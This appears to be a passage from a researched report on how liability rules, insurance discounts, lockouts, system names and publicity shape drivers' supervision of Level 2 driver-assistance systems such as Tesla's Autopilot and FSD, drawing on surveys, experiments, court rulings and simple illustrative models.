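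People with some experience of driver assistance were wrong more often. In the Autopilot scenario, 19% of those who had driven a car with at least one such feature answered wrongly, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Among people who said they knew a great deal about cars that can drive themselves, 35% were wrong, compared with 13% of people who were not aware of such cars. Part of the difference may be that less experienced people were readier to say they didn't know. Still, it's a bad sign if people who feel well informed are more likely to expect someone else to be blamed.

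These figures don't describe Level 2 owners, because some respondents had no driving licence and "experience" could mean only having driven a car with a lane departure warning. Moss and colleagues also caution that the answers they marked as correct may not match the law exactly.

For every system, more people said the driver was fully responsible legally than said the driver had to pay full attention. For Full Self-Driving the figures were 45% and 33%, so at least 12% of respondents held the driver fully responsible without saying that full attention was needed. Some of them didn't know how much attention the system required. Others presumably thought it was enough to be ready to take over in some situations, even though they knew the driver would be liable for a crash.

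## Whether being held responsible makes people monitor better

Drivers who expect to pay for a crash have a reason to watch the road, but it may be too weak to change their behaviour, or it may lead them to leave the system off instead of watching it more closely. Economists have modelled how liability affects care, and psychologists have tested whether people check automation more when they expect to explain themselves afterwards. There is much less evidence from actual driving.

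### A simple model of care

In an illustrative model, a driver chooses how much attention, x, to give the road. Each unit of attention is a burden of c to the driver, because watching a car drive itself is dull and there are other things to do. With no attention, the expected harm from crashes would be H. Attention reduces this to He^(−kx), where k is how quickly harm falls as attention rises. The driver expects to bear a share s of the harm, while an insurer, the carmaker or the victims bear the rest. The numbers below are invented.

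The driver picks x to minimise their own cost:

Cost to the driver = cx + sHe^(−kx)

Slightly more attention costs the driver c per unit and saves them skHe^(−kx) per unit. The saving shrinks as attention increases, so the driver should stop adding attention when the two are equal, at c = skHe^(−kx). Solving for x gives the driver's best choice:

x* = (1/k) ln(skH/c)

If skH is smaller than c, even a little attention costs the driver more than it saves, and x* is zero.

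The table uses c = 1, k = 1 and H = 20. It also shows what happens if the driver can manage at most 2 units of attention because, as Beckers and colleagues note, people are bad at staying vigilant while supervising automation, even for short periods.

| Share of harm the driver expects to bear | Attention with no limit | Remaining harm | Attention with a limit of 2 | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
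| 100% | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 10 | 0.7 | 10 |

Without a limit on attention, a driver who bears less of the harm is always less attentive. With attention limited to 2 units, the driver's share of the harm affects attention only up to about 37% (e^2/20), the share at which they would choose exactly 2 units. A court that raised the share from 40% to 100% would punish careless drivers more without making them more attentive.

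Drivers can also be hurt in their own crashes, no matter who pays the damages. If 8 of the 20 units of harm were injuries to the driver, the driver's share of the harm would be at least 0.4. This driver would already be watching as closely as they could, so liability would not improve their monitoring.

But this assumes that the driver knows how often the system fails. In the formula, s and H appear only multiplied together, so a driver who expects to bear all the harm but thinks H is 2 instead of 20 will give 0.7 units of attention, the same as a driver who knows H is 20 but expects to bear a tenth of the harm. An owner who has seen only clean drives could easily make a mistake of that size. Telling this owner about the law would do little, because they don't expect a crash.

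### When liability leads to disuse

Drivers can also avoid liability for the system's mistakes by not using it. Suppose the same driver's total burden from driving by hand is 3.5 units, counting both effort and the harm they expect to bear. If their attention is limited to 2 units and they bear half the harm, their burden from using the system is about 3.4 units (2 for attention and 1.4 for harm), so they use it. If they bear all the harm, that burden rises to 4.7 units, so they drive by hand.

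Raising the driver's share of liability from 0.37 to about 0.55 has no effect. Above that, the driver stops using the system instead of supervising it better. This increases the danger if the person causes more than 2.7 units of harm when driving unaided, perhaps because they are often tired.

Many drivers would probably do something in between, such as using the system only on familiar highways or taking over earlier at junctions. These responses could be sensible, but counting the system's users would not reveal them.

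### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost of harm, as with the driver who has a 10% share. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, examine a related problem on roads used by both human drivers and fully autonomous cars.

The model has three levels. A lawmaker sets standards of care for human drivers and autonomous cars to minimise the total cost of crashes and precautions. The manufacturer then decides how much to spend on sensors, which determines how careful its cars are. Human drivers decide how careful to be when they meet one of these cars.

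As in the simpler model, a human driver weighs the cost of taking care against a share of the expected crash loss. But here the share depends on how careful the driver was compared with the other party, a rule lawyers call comparative negligence. If d and a are the care taken by the driver and the autonomous car, and D and A are the standards the law sets for them, then:

Driver's share = (D/d) / (D/d + A/a)

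If both sides take equal care and face equal standards, each bears half the loss. The driver's share rises to two-thirds if they take half as much care, or if their care stays the same but the lawmaker doubles the standard for human drivers. This rule gives drivers more reason to be careful than a fixed share would, because care reduces their share of the loss as well as the chance of a crash.

In their simulations, Di and colleagues found that human drivers may become less careful if they think the roads have become safer. They call this moral hazard too, although the driver relaxes because the other car will probably avoid a collision, not because somebody else will pay for one. In the simple model, H falls but s doesn't. If a better system cuts H from 20 to 5, drivers who bear all the harm and have no limit on attention reduce their attention from 3.0 to 1.6. The remaining harm is still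 1, because the drop in attention offsets the whole improvement.

The exact cancellation comes from the formula chosen here, and a partial loss of the benefit seems more likely in practice. Di and colleagues cite work by Chatterjee and Davis on rear-end crashes in which drivers reacted more slowly and followed more closely as autonomous cars became more common, offsetting part of the safety benefit.

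Di and colleagues leave out Level 2 cars because modelling them would require a much better understanding of how people interact with automation. The careless person in their model drives the other car, and nobody supervises the autonomous one. A Level 2 driver sits in the car that might crash, which should make them more careful than a stranger who expects that car to get out of the way. But they also see it drive well every day, which may make them less careful.

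### Experiments on accountability

Liability is one form of accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to others. Researchers can't easily make volunteers liable for a crash, but they can tell volunteers they will have to explain their performance.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students who were monitoring an automated aid. The accountable students missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions, as Wilkins (2019) notes in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. The students who improved had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A driver facing liability is in a similar position, because a court will ask about the crash and the driver's conduct as a whole.

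The students in Skitka's NASA experiment missed more than a third of the events their aid didn't announce, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Overconfidence in the aid therefore can't explain why they didn't check the other instruments enough. Accountability could plausibly help, because it gives people a reason to act on doubts they already have.

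The evidence from pilots is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe accountability experiments in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Varying the accountability demands on the pilots did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. The same was true of students who felt accountable.

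This comparison can't show whether feeling accountable made the pilots check, because the researchers could assign accountability at random but not the feeling. A conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. Pilots who had checked thoroughly might also have been more willing to say that they felt accountable. The researchers made the comparison after the fact, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. Pilots' descriptions of their own decisions were not very reliable either. Many remembered seeing cues that they expected to see but that had not been there.

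Accountability might still help drivers, despite the null result in pilots. Commercial pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so having to answer to a researcher too may have added little. Nobody reviews an ordinary commuter's driving, so accountability may improve a commuter's monitoring more.

Accountability had a clearer benefit in a smaller experiment. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and some students were held accountable for their performance. Students with the 60% aid made more errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

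If the groups were equal in size, each had only 13 students, so the result needs repeating. Students whose aid was wrong four times in ten would also see errors constantly, and accountability may have stopped them from going along with advice they had good reason to question. A Level 2 car, by contrast, may drive for weeks without a serious mistake, so its driver has to stay ready for an error they may never have seen.

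### Whether the effect would last on the road

Most experiments on accountability have an authority figure in the room, whereas an owner usually drives alone or with family. Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data.

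The two groups differed significantly on 3 of the 11 measures: how much they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly on the combined score, on any of the six measures of workload, or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability. The interview seems to have changed how people played, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them better at working with automation. People who think nobody is collecting data might also just take the game less seriously.

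Another difficulty is that the interview was certain and would happen soon, whereas a driver has to explain a lapse only if it leads to a crash or a police stop, and most lapses lead to neither. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short. A driver would have to keep feeling accountable through months of uneventful commutes.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate how careless people are, because participants often have nothing to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies of whether people rely too much on automated recommendations. Nine found that they did, but five of those used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker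 evidence of overreliance, or none. The survey attributes much of the difference to incentives, but the experts also knew more about the work.

Drivers have a far greater stake than someone paid by the task, so their supervision might respond less to any further incentive. Making the automation easier to check may also improve supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In the care model, making checking easier lowers c, which increases attention without threatening the driver.

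### Feeling responsible on the road

In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) studied this question in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. In June 2019, 20 people each drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 90 minutes. The car had a Level 2 system and what appeared to be a Level 4 system, which does all the driving within set conditions and doesn't need a person as backup. A test driver hidden in the back seat actually did the Level 4 driving. Before the drive, the researchers explained to participants, in writing and aloud, what each mode could do and who was responsible.

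Only two of the 20 drivers felt responsible exactly when they were. Most of the others felt responsible in both modes, so their mistake was about the Level 4 system, where they weren't responsible. Drivers who keep watching when they don't need to waste some effort but don't put anyone in danger.

In the interviews about the Level 2 system, nine drivers said they felt responsible because they were monitoring or steering, but some thought the steering was so good that they didn't need to intervene. Many overlooked the hold-the-wheel icon until the car also sounded a chime. If drivers feel responsible because they are steering, that feeling may fade as better systems leave them less to do. But two drivers said they felt responsible simply because they were in the driver's seat, which won't change however good the steering gets.

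Erhardsson and Lidander (2020), in a thesis also called *Who's in charge?*, reanalysed data from a Volvo study and interviewed frequent users of an automated system. They concluded that drivers' sense of responsibility depended on the road environment, their trust in the system, their experience and how much control they felt they had. Drivers also felt different kinds of responsibility, such as keeping people safe or watching in situations they trusted the car less to handle. A driver could therefore feel fully responsible for the passengers but see no need to watch the road on an easy stretch of highway. Erhardsson and Lidander also tested a dashboard symbol meant to show who was responsible, and found that a symbol alone was not enough.

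Erhardsson and Lidander state that they are assuming people who feel responsible will also act more responsibly. Interviews can't test this. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) proposes a closer test, which combines drivers' accounts of their responsibility and control with a record of what they do. A partly automated car overtakes on a two-lane road, and the automation sometimes fails without warning and steers towards another vehicle. This could show whether the drivers who feel most responsible are also the ones who correct the car in time.

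*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an analysis of several studies which found that automation can improve drivers' awareness of the traffic if they are motivated to watch it or a researcher tells them to. They can use the effort they save on steering to look around. So drivers can supervise well, at least for a while, when they have a reason to.

But knowing that they are responsible does not make every driver act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The system they used was highly reliable but eventually failed to avoid a car or a bag in the road. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Neither reminders to watch the road nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility prevented these crashes.

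These drivers were watching, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the object. The threat of a lawsuit would probably not have helped, because they realised too late that they had to act. The result weakens the case for relying on liability instead of teaching drivers where the system fails, although the instructions may still have prevented some crashes.

No study appears to have measured where drivers look under different liability rules. Researchers could do this in a simulator by giving volunteers a bonus and deducting 10%, 50% or 100% of the cost of any crash from it. They would record where drivers looked, how soon they braked and whether they switched the system off, to distinguish better supervision from disuse. If attention is limited as in the care model, drivers should monitor noticeably more at 50% than at 10%, but hardly any more at 100% than at 50%. The experiment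 would have to run for several weeks, because any effect could wear off.

### Whether liability would put people off

A consumer survey reported in The Shop, a trade magazine, provides some evidence on whether liability would keep drivers from using these systems. In it, 41% of respondents said they would rarely or never use a car's self-driving features if doing so made the driver liable for a crash. Asked about buying, 35% said they would not buy a car with such features if the driver were liable, while 20% said it would not affect their decision.

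Drivers of Level 2 cars are normally liable already. If owners did what people told the survey they would do, many would stop using their systems once they learned this. That seems unlikely given the rapid growth in FSD subscriptions. But the respondents may have been imagining a more advanced car, and their most common answer was that the maker of the software or hardware would be liable.

In the survey, 49% of respondents also said they would be more stressed using the features if the driver were liable, and 13% said they would be less stressed. The added stress might make some drivers watch the road more closely and others just enjoy the drive less, but the reported answers don't distinguish between these groups.

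People seem least sure of their legal position when a human and a machine share the driving. The Drive's *Liability Concerns Make Consumers Wary of Self-Driving Cars, Survey Says* describes a J.D. Power survey in which 51% of drivers said they would sue after a crash involving a Level 5 car, one with no manual controls. Respondents were unsure whether they would sue over a crash in a less automated car. A liability rule that drivers don't understand is unlikely to have much effect on how they supervise.

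### Insurance discounts and safety scores

Insurance weakens the financial effect of liability, because the insurer pays most of the damages. The driver still pays any deductible and perhaps a higher premium later, and still faces any prison sentence. To limit moral hazard, insurers can charge careful drivers less, but they need a way to tell who is careful.

Tesla sells its own car insurance and uses data from the car to set monthly premiums. The premium depends partly on a Safety Score, based on behaviour such as hard braking, and partly on how much the customer uses FSD. Under the terms in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*, eligible customers get a bigger reduction the more they drive with FSD on. Depending on the state, the reduction is applied as a discount or through the latest version of the Safety Score.

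Earlier terms quoted by Electrek offered up to 10% off certain coverages to owners who used FSD for at least half of their miles. This discount gave owners a reason to use the system more, but not to watch it more closely. For example, an owner who drives 1,000 miles a month and uses FSD for 450 of them needs 50 more to get the full discount, and might reach that by leaving the system on through a construction zone where they used to switch it off.

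The newest version of the score strengthens that incentive. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that every mile with FSD on now counts as a perfect 100 for new policies in Arizona, Illinois, Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia. According to InsuranceNewsNet, Tesla said the change would help customers "maintain a higher average safety score over time". If the average is weighted by miles, an owner who scores 80 when driving by hand can raise their score to 90 by using FSD for half their miles, and owners who score lower by hand gain even more.

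Tesla penalises some inattention. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives a formula that predicts collisions per million miles driven without FSD. The formula multiplies a base of about 0.328 by a factor for each kind of risky behaviour. For one unit of forced disengagement, when the car shuts the assistance off, the factor is 1.181, down from 1.323 in one of Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. These factors come from a statistical model of crashes, so the smaller penalty doesn't necessarily mean that Tesla cares less about attention.

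Another rule in the formula probably helps supervision. Tesla doesn't score what the driver does in the first five seconds after the assistance is switched off, so a driver who takes over and brakes hard to avoid a truck doesn't lose points for braking. Without this exemption, an owner worried about their premium might hesitate to brake in an emergency.

Like Tesla, the American insurer Lemonade rewards use of the system. According to InsideEVs, it offers a discount of roughly 50% for FSD, starting in Arizona and then Oregon, and has promised to cut its prices further as the software gets safer. Such a discount can make sense for an insurer even if drivers watch less, because the cost of claims will still fall if the car prevents more crashes than inattentive drivers cause. In the care model, a discount reduces the cost of using the system but leaves the driver's share of the harm unchanged,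 so it encourages drivers to use the system but not to supervise it more closely.

Tesla's records could show whether the discounts also affect supervision. Tesla could compare attention warnings per thousand miles of FSD between customers in the six states who took out policies just before the new score began in April 2026 and those who did so just after. It could also compare customers elsewhere with Californians who choose to receive a Safety Score, which Tesla says is only educational there and doesn't affect their premium. That comparison would be less reliable because California's roads and traffic differ from those of other states, and the people who ask for a score are probably more careful than most.

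### Lockouts and suspensions

Lockouts and Tesla's strikes, unlike liability, penalise a driver for inattention before it leads to a crash. A driver is also much more likely to face them than to be held liable for a crash. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver makes two trips a day and looks away long enough to force a shut-off on 1 trip in 50. That driver will have about 15 forced shut-offs a year, probably starting within the first month or so. If the same habit gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash each year, they could easily go a lifetime without one.

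Owners probably learn more easily from a small, prompt penalty than from a severe one that may never come. Suspending the feature for a few days also has the greatest effect on the owners who rely on it most. But if a suspended owner then drives by hand, the suspension has the same drawback as anything else that stops owners from using the feature, and a drowsy owner may be worse off without the assistance.

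In the IIHS survey of regular users, a slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But most respondents agreed that they would feel safer with lockouts after interviewers explained their purpose. This is encouraging for carmakers that worry about annoying their customers, though people may be more tolerant in a survey than when their own car has just locked them out of the system.

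Suspensions depend on what the sensors can detect, so they encourage drivers to do whatever the sensors register as attention. Some owners keep light pressure on the wheel for this reason. A camera is harder to fool, and a driver who has to face the road will see more of it. But the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track were looking at the object, so a camera would not have warned them.

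## How the reputation of a system and its maker affects vigilance

Most buyers have an opinion of a Level 2 system before they first switch it on, based on its name, advertisements, news of crashes or what people say about the company. This reputation could affect how closely an owner watches the road in three ways. It sets the owner's trust before they have driven the car, and it may change how they interpret a near-miss. An owner who has paid for the system and praised it to friends also has a stake in believing that it was a good choice.

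Reputation's effect on initial trust is the only effect with much direct evidence, mainly from a survey about system names. VTTI, a transport research institute at Virginia Tech, also found that drivers who thought more highly of their cars' automated features felt more comfortable doing other things while using them. But these drivers had already used the features, so their opinions may have come from good experiences with them rather than from reputation.

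The effects of reputation on near-misses and on owners' willingness to find fault are conjecture. Psychologists have long found that people discount evidence against their beliefs and justify choices they have already made. Car owners probably do the same, but those studies didn't measure how closely anyone supervises a driver-assistance system.

It matters which of these effects are real, because some would fade with experience and others wouldn't. As an invented example, suppose a system has a near-miss on 5% of drives. A new owner treats its reputation as if it were 100 earlier drives, then adds their own:

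Estimated rate = (near-misses expected from reputation + near-misses counted) / (100 + own drives)

| Owner's estimate of the near-miss rate | Good reputation | Bad reputation | Good reputation, and the owner dismisses half of the near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first drive | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| After 40 drives, with 2 near-misses | 2.1% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| After 1,000 drives, with 50 near-misses | 4.6% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

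Owners who count every near-miss against the system end up with an estimate close to 5%, whatever they had heard about it beforehand. Owners who blame half of the near-misses on faded lane markings or other drivers settle on an estimate of 2.5%, however long they drive. If reputation only sets initial trust, it matters mostly in the first months.

How owners pay for a system may affect how much they feel they need to defend buying it. In the United States, Tesla now sells FSD only as a $99 monthly subscription, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. A disappointed subscriber can cancel, while someone who paid up front has a larger purchase to justify.

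### System names and autonowashing

Autonowashing means presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is. The researcher Liza Dixon introduced the term in 2020 by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. Autonowashing can involve a product name, an advertisement or an executive's remark, each of which may be defensible on its own.

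The best-known experiment on system names dates from 2018, when few Americans had driven a car with a Level 2 system. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, picked at random, so about 800 people judged each name. Drivers were told the names but not the brands or what the systems could do.

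In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Autopilot also had the highest share of respondents who considered each of the other behaviours in the survey safe, including texting and reading a book. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other names.

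With about 800 answers per name, a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. But the word "Autopilot" may not explain all of it, because the name was already famous. Some respondents must have recognised it as Tesla's, and they may have been judging what they had heard about Tesla cars. This matters to a regulator because banning a name doesn't change the product's reputation.

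The answers about Super Cruise suggest that people were guessing from the systems' names. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, yet only 27% thought doing so was safe, compared with 33% for ProPILOT Assist, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist*.

Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* quotes Tesla as objecting that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. This is a fair objection to applying the result to owners. In the later IIHS survey of regular users, fewer Autopilot users than Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. If the name alone determined owners' trust, more Autopilot users than Super Cruise users should have been comfortable doing so.

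Some drivers discover what a system can and can't do once they use it, as InsideEVs argued drivers do, but five of the nine Iowa commuters interviewed after a week with Autopilot still overestimated it.

### Rulings on Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought the most important case over the names of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive autonomously then and still can't, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

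An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that the name Autopilot was misleading. The judge wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name.

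Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a product in the United States in January 2026, and the next month the DMV confirmed that the company had complied with the ruling. Tesla then sued to overturn it. The company wants to regain the right to use both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to ArcaMax.

Tesla argues that the DMV has shown no evidence that any Californian consumer was actually confused. According to heise, the company also says that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the car is not autonomous and needs constant supervision. The 2018 survey is some evidence of confusion, but it was national and most respondents had never owned a Tesla. The argument about warnings is weaker as a claim about safety, since explicit instructions did not prevent the test-track crashes described earlier.

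Adding "(Supervised)" may not help much either, since it barely changed how much attention people in the British survey thought the system required.

Tesla has done better against customers who want compensation. In October 2026 a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88 owners who said Tesla had not delivered the self-driving it promised. Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol* that, in the court's view, the FSD package never promised cars that drive without human involvement, and Tesla had already delivered some of the package's features. The case also shows that some owners do not defend their purchase.

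An American appeals court blocked a joint lawsuit by Californian Tesla buyers because they may have seen different things before they bought their cars. A lower court had found that thousands of buyers were probably exposed to a claim on Tesla's website that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. According to Claims Journal, the appeals judges said the plaintiffs couldn't show that all the buyers had been exposed to it. Researchers who want to blame an owner's inattention on advertising have the same difficulty, since they rarely know which advertisements the owner saw.

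To help win approval in Europe, Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, but keeps the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on its American site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). *Aus FSD wird Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the German government had demanded the change. When the Dutch regulator approved the system in April, it stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving".

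The new name makes it possible to test whether names affect supervision. Researchers could compare Dutch drivers who started using the system shortly before the change with those who started shortly after, and see which group got more attention warnings. Most of the later group would probably have heard of Full Self-Driving, though. Comparing Europeans with Americans wouldn't work as well, because the version the Dutch approved is more restrictive than the American one.

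### Promoting FSD to very old drivers

In 2026 Tesla published posts promoting FSD as a way for old people to keep their independence. Osmonbekov (2026) describes several of them in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. In March Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying FSD in a Cybertruck, and commented that the system "can give you back your freedom". In July it posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego who uses her Tesla for errands and family visits. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Tesla self-driving "enables safer mobility for senior citizens".

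In April Musk had also shared another user's video of a 93-year-old woman whose Tesla drove her through suburbs and along highways. She ate gelato, chatted to the car's voice assistant and never had to take over.

Tesla tells drivers to pay closer attention than these videos show. Its account of a 93-year-old customer, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026), mentions that she can visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote adds that the driver must "remain attentive and ready to take over at any time" and that the vehicle is not autonomous. At an average of 60 miles per hour, the trip would take nearly seven hours, and few people of any age could watch a car drive itself for that long without their attention drifting.

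Tesla says FSD helps older people travel safely, provided that they supervise it. The promotion and the footnote don't strictly contradict each other, because a 93-year-old can be an attentive driver. Electrek's *Tesla carelessly promotes 'Full Self-Driving' for driver losing his eyesight* (2026) reports a much clearer conflict. Tesla's North American account had promoted an interview with a Cybertruck buyer who said his eye doctor recommended FSD because he was losing his sight, but supervising FSD requires a driver to see the hazards it misses.

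Two personal injury lawyers made a similar objection to Osmonbekov. One, Brian White, said that slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems may make people want the system and also make them a poor backup for it. Lawyers who bring crash cases have an interest in finding fault with carmakers, but Osmonbekov supports the objection with a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals.

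FSD has had trouble at traffic signals too. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 after identifying six reports of Teslas running a red light with FSD on and hitting another car. Four of the reports involved injuries. A driver who is prone to mistakes at the same junctions as the car will catch fewer of its errors there than an average driver would.

The system may still make an older person safer if they would otherwise drive unaided, because it keeps the car in its lane and brakes for traffic. *How a 98-Year-Old Uses Tesla FSD and Grok Every Day*, by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, also describes a recent update that can switch FSD on to avoid an imminent collision or when it detects that the driver is distracted. But someone who would otherwise get a lift takes on a new risk. Lois said in her video that she no longer has to wait for someone, which suggests that FSD replaced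 at least some lifts.

The videos might also lead younger viewers to conclude that the car needs little supervision, since a 93-year-old can supervise it while eating gelato. This is conjecture, because the view counts and the lawyers' comments don't show how anyone drove afterwards.

### Crashes and failures in the news

Bad publicity might make owners more vigilant or lead them to stop using the system, or they might dismiss the publicity as unfair. One Tesla driver, mentioned earlier, cut back on some Autopilot features after reading about a crash.

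Owners react to news about a system, and how useful their reaction is depends on what they learn from it. In February 2026 an owner posted a video of a Tesla and said it had tried to drive into a lake with FSD on. The video had over 1.2 million views within hours, according to Electrek (2026). A viewer learned that a recent version could make a serious mistake near water, and might now take over before a boat ramp. Like other clips, the video did not help viewers estimate how often such mistakes happen.

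Early reports can also get the cause wrong. After the Tesla crash that killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, the driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. Fortune (2026) reports that the crash drew national attention partly because Musk was trying to reassure the public about the technology. About a month later, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software.

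An owner who saw only the first reports might start to distrust FSD on quiet streets for no good reason, while one who saw only the correction might decide that the system is safe and that crashes are the fault of bad drivers. Neither would necessarily learn that the accelerator overrides the system, which is the practical lesson.

The two announcements also make a before-and-after study possible. If bad publicity improves supervision, attention warnings per thousand miles in Tesla's records should fall after the crash and perhaps rise again after the investigators' findings. Researchers could use Ford and GM owners as a comparison to account for holiday traffic and other changes that summer. They would also have to count the people who stopped using FSD. If the least attentive drivers gave it up first, the average would improve even though nobody was watching more closely.

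### Public trust in Level 2 systems

In the United States, public trust in Level 2 systems has risen despite years of crash reports. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published in April 2026, combines seven annual surveys of roughly 2,000 people each. Respondents first watched a video about the levels of automation, and the analysis included only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it.

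Over the period, more drivers trusted Level 2 technology to reduce the chance of a crash, and more named it as the level they would feel safest with. Drivers also became less worried about every problem the surveys listed. Trust in Levels 4 and 5, which don't need a driver's supervision, fell.

The foundation suggests that news about robotaxis helps to explain the doubts about higher levels of automation. Reporters had covered robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through active police scenes. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the surveys didn't ask what news people had seen. It also doesn't explain why trust in Level 2 cars rose over the same years, even though their fatal crashes were in the news. People may have been reassured by having a driver in charge, or by using simpler versions of the technology in their own cars.

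A smaller group of 316 drivers answered both early and late in the period, and their preferences seemed to converge on Levels 2 and 3. Of the about 33 drivers who had first preferred a car with no automation beyond warnings and momentary help, 48.5% later chose a higher level. Of the about 49 who had first preferred Level 5, 57.1% later chose a lower one. Both groups were small, and part of this pattern is unavoidable because people at either end of the scale can move in only one direction.

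More trust doesn't necessarily mean less vigilance. The video said Level 2 requires the driver to be in control at all times, so a respondent could reasonably trust an attentive driver with such a system. In 2025, 44% of respondents were still very or extremely concerned about over-reliance on Level 2 technology, and 30.1% about distraction. Many people therefore know about the general danger, but the survey didn't ask whether they expected to be careless themselves.

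These figures describe the average driver's view of Level 2 technology, not any brand's reputation, and they can't show how one event changed opinion. The surveys run around July and August each year, so the 2025 survey would have captured at most the first reactions to the Benavides verdict that August.

### Safety data that drivers cannot see

Owners could rely less on reputation if they knew how often and where the system fails. Tesla publishes some crash statistics, and in April 2026 Musk promoted figures suggesting that FSD was about seven times safer than the average American driver. The crash rate with FSD was one every 5 to 7 million miles, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Amplifies Tesla FSD Safety Data as 7x Safer Than Humans* (2026). The next month, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla's statistics were highly exaggerated.

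Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to earlier reporting that Osmonbekov cites. That is nearly 90 times as frequent as one crash in 5 million miles. The two figures aren't comparable, because robotaxis drive only in the city and the counts may not include the same kinds of crash. But an owner who sees both can't easily tell which is closer to the crash rate on their own commute.

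Owners could not work out how much supervision FSD needs from even an accurate crash rate, because the rate comes from driving that people supervised. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles and drivers correct 98% of these mistakes, so that there is one crash every 5 million miles. If drivers hear that figure, relax and correct only 90%, there would be one crash every million miles.

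European regulators have tested the system but have not published their findings. In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report that the Dutch regulator, RDW, won't explain how it evaluated FSD or why it judged the system safe. RDW says releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed RDW for confidentiality since late 2024.

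RDW also says that it ran its own tests, on public roads as well as closed tracks, instead of relying on Tesla's figures. If so, drivers have more reason to trust its approval than an advertisement. But Dutch owners still have to trust RDW's judgement without knowing what the tests covered, and they can't learn from the approval where they should be ready to brake. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that the regulator was withholding far too much.

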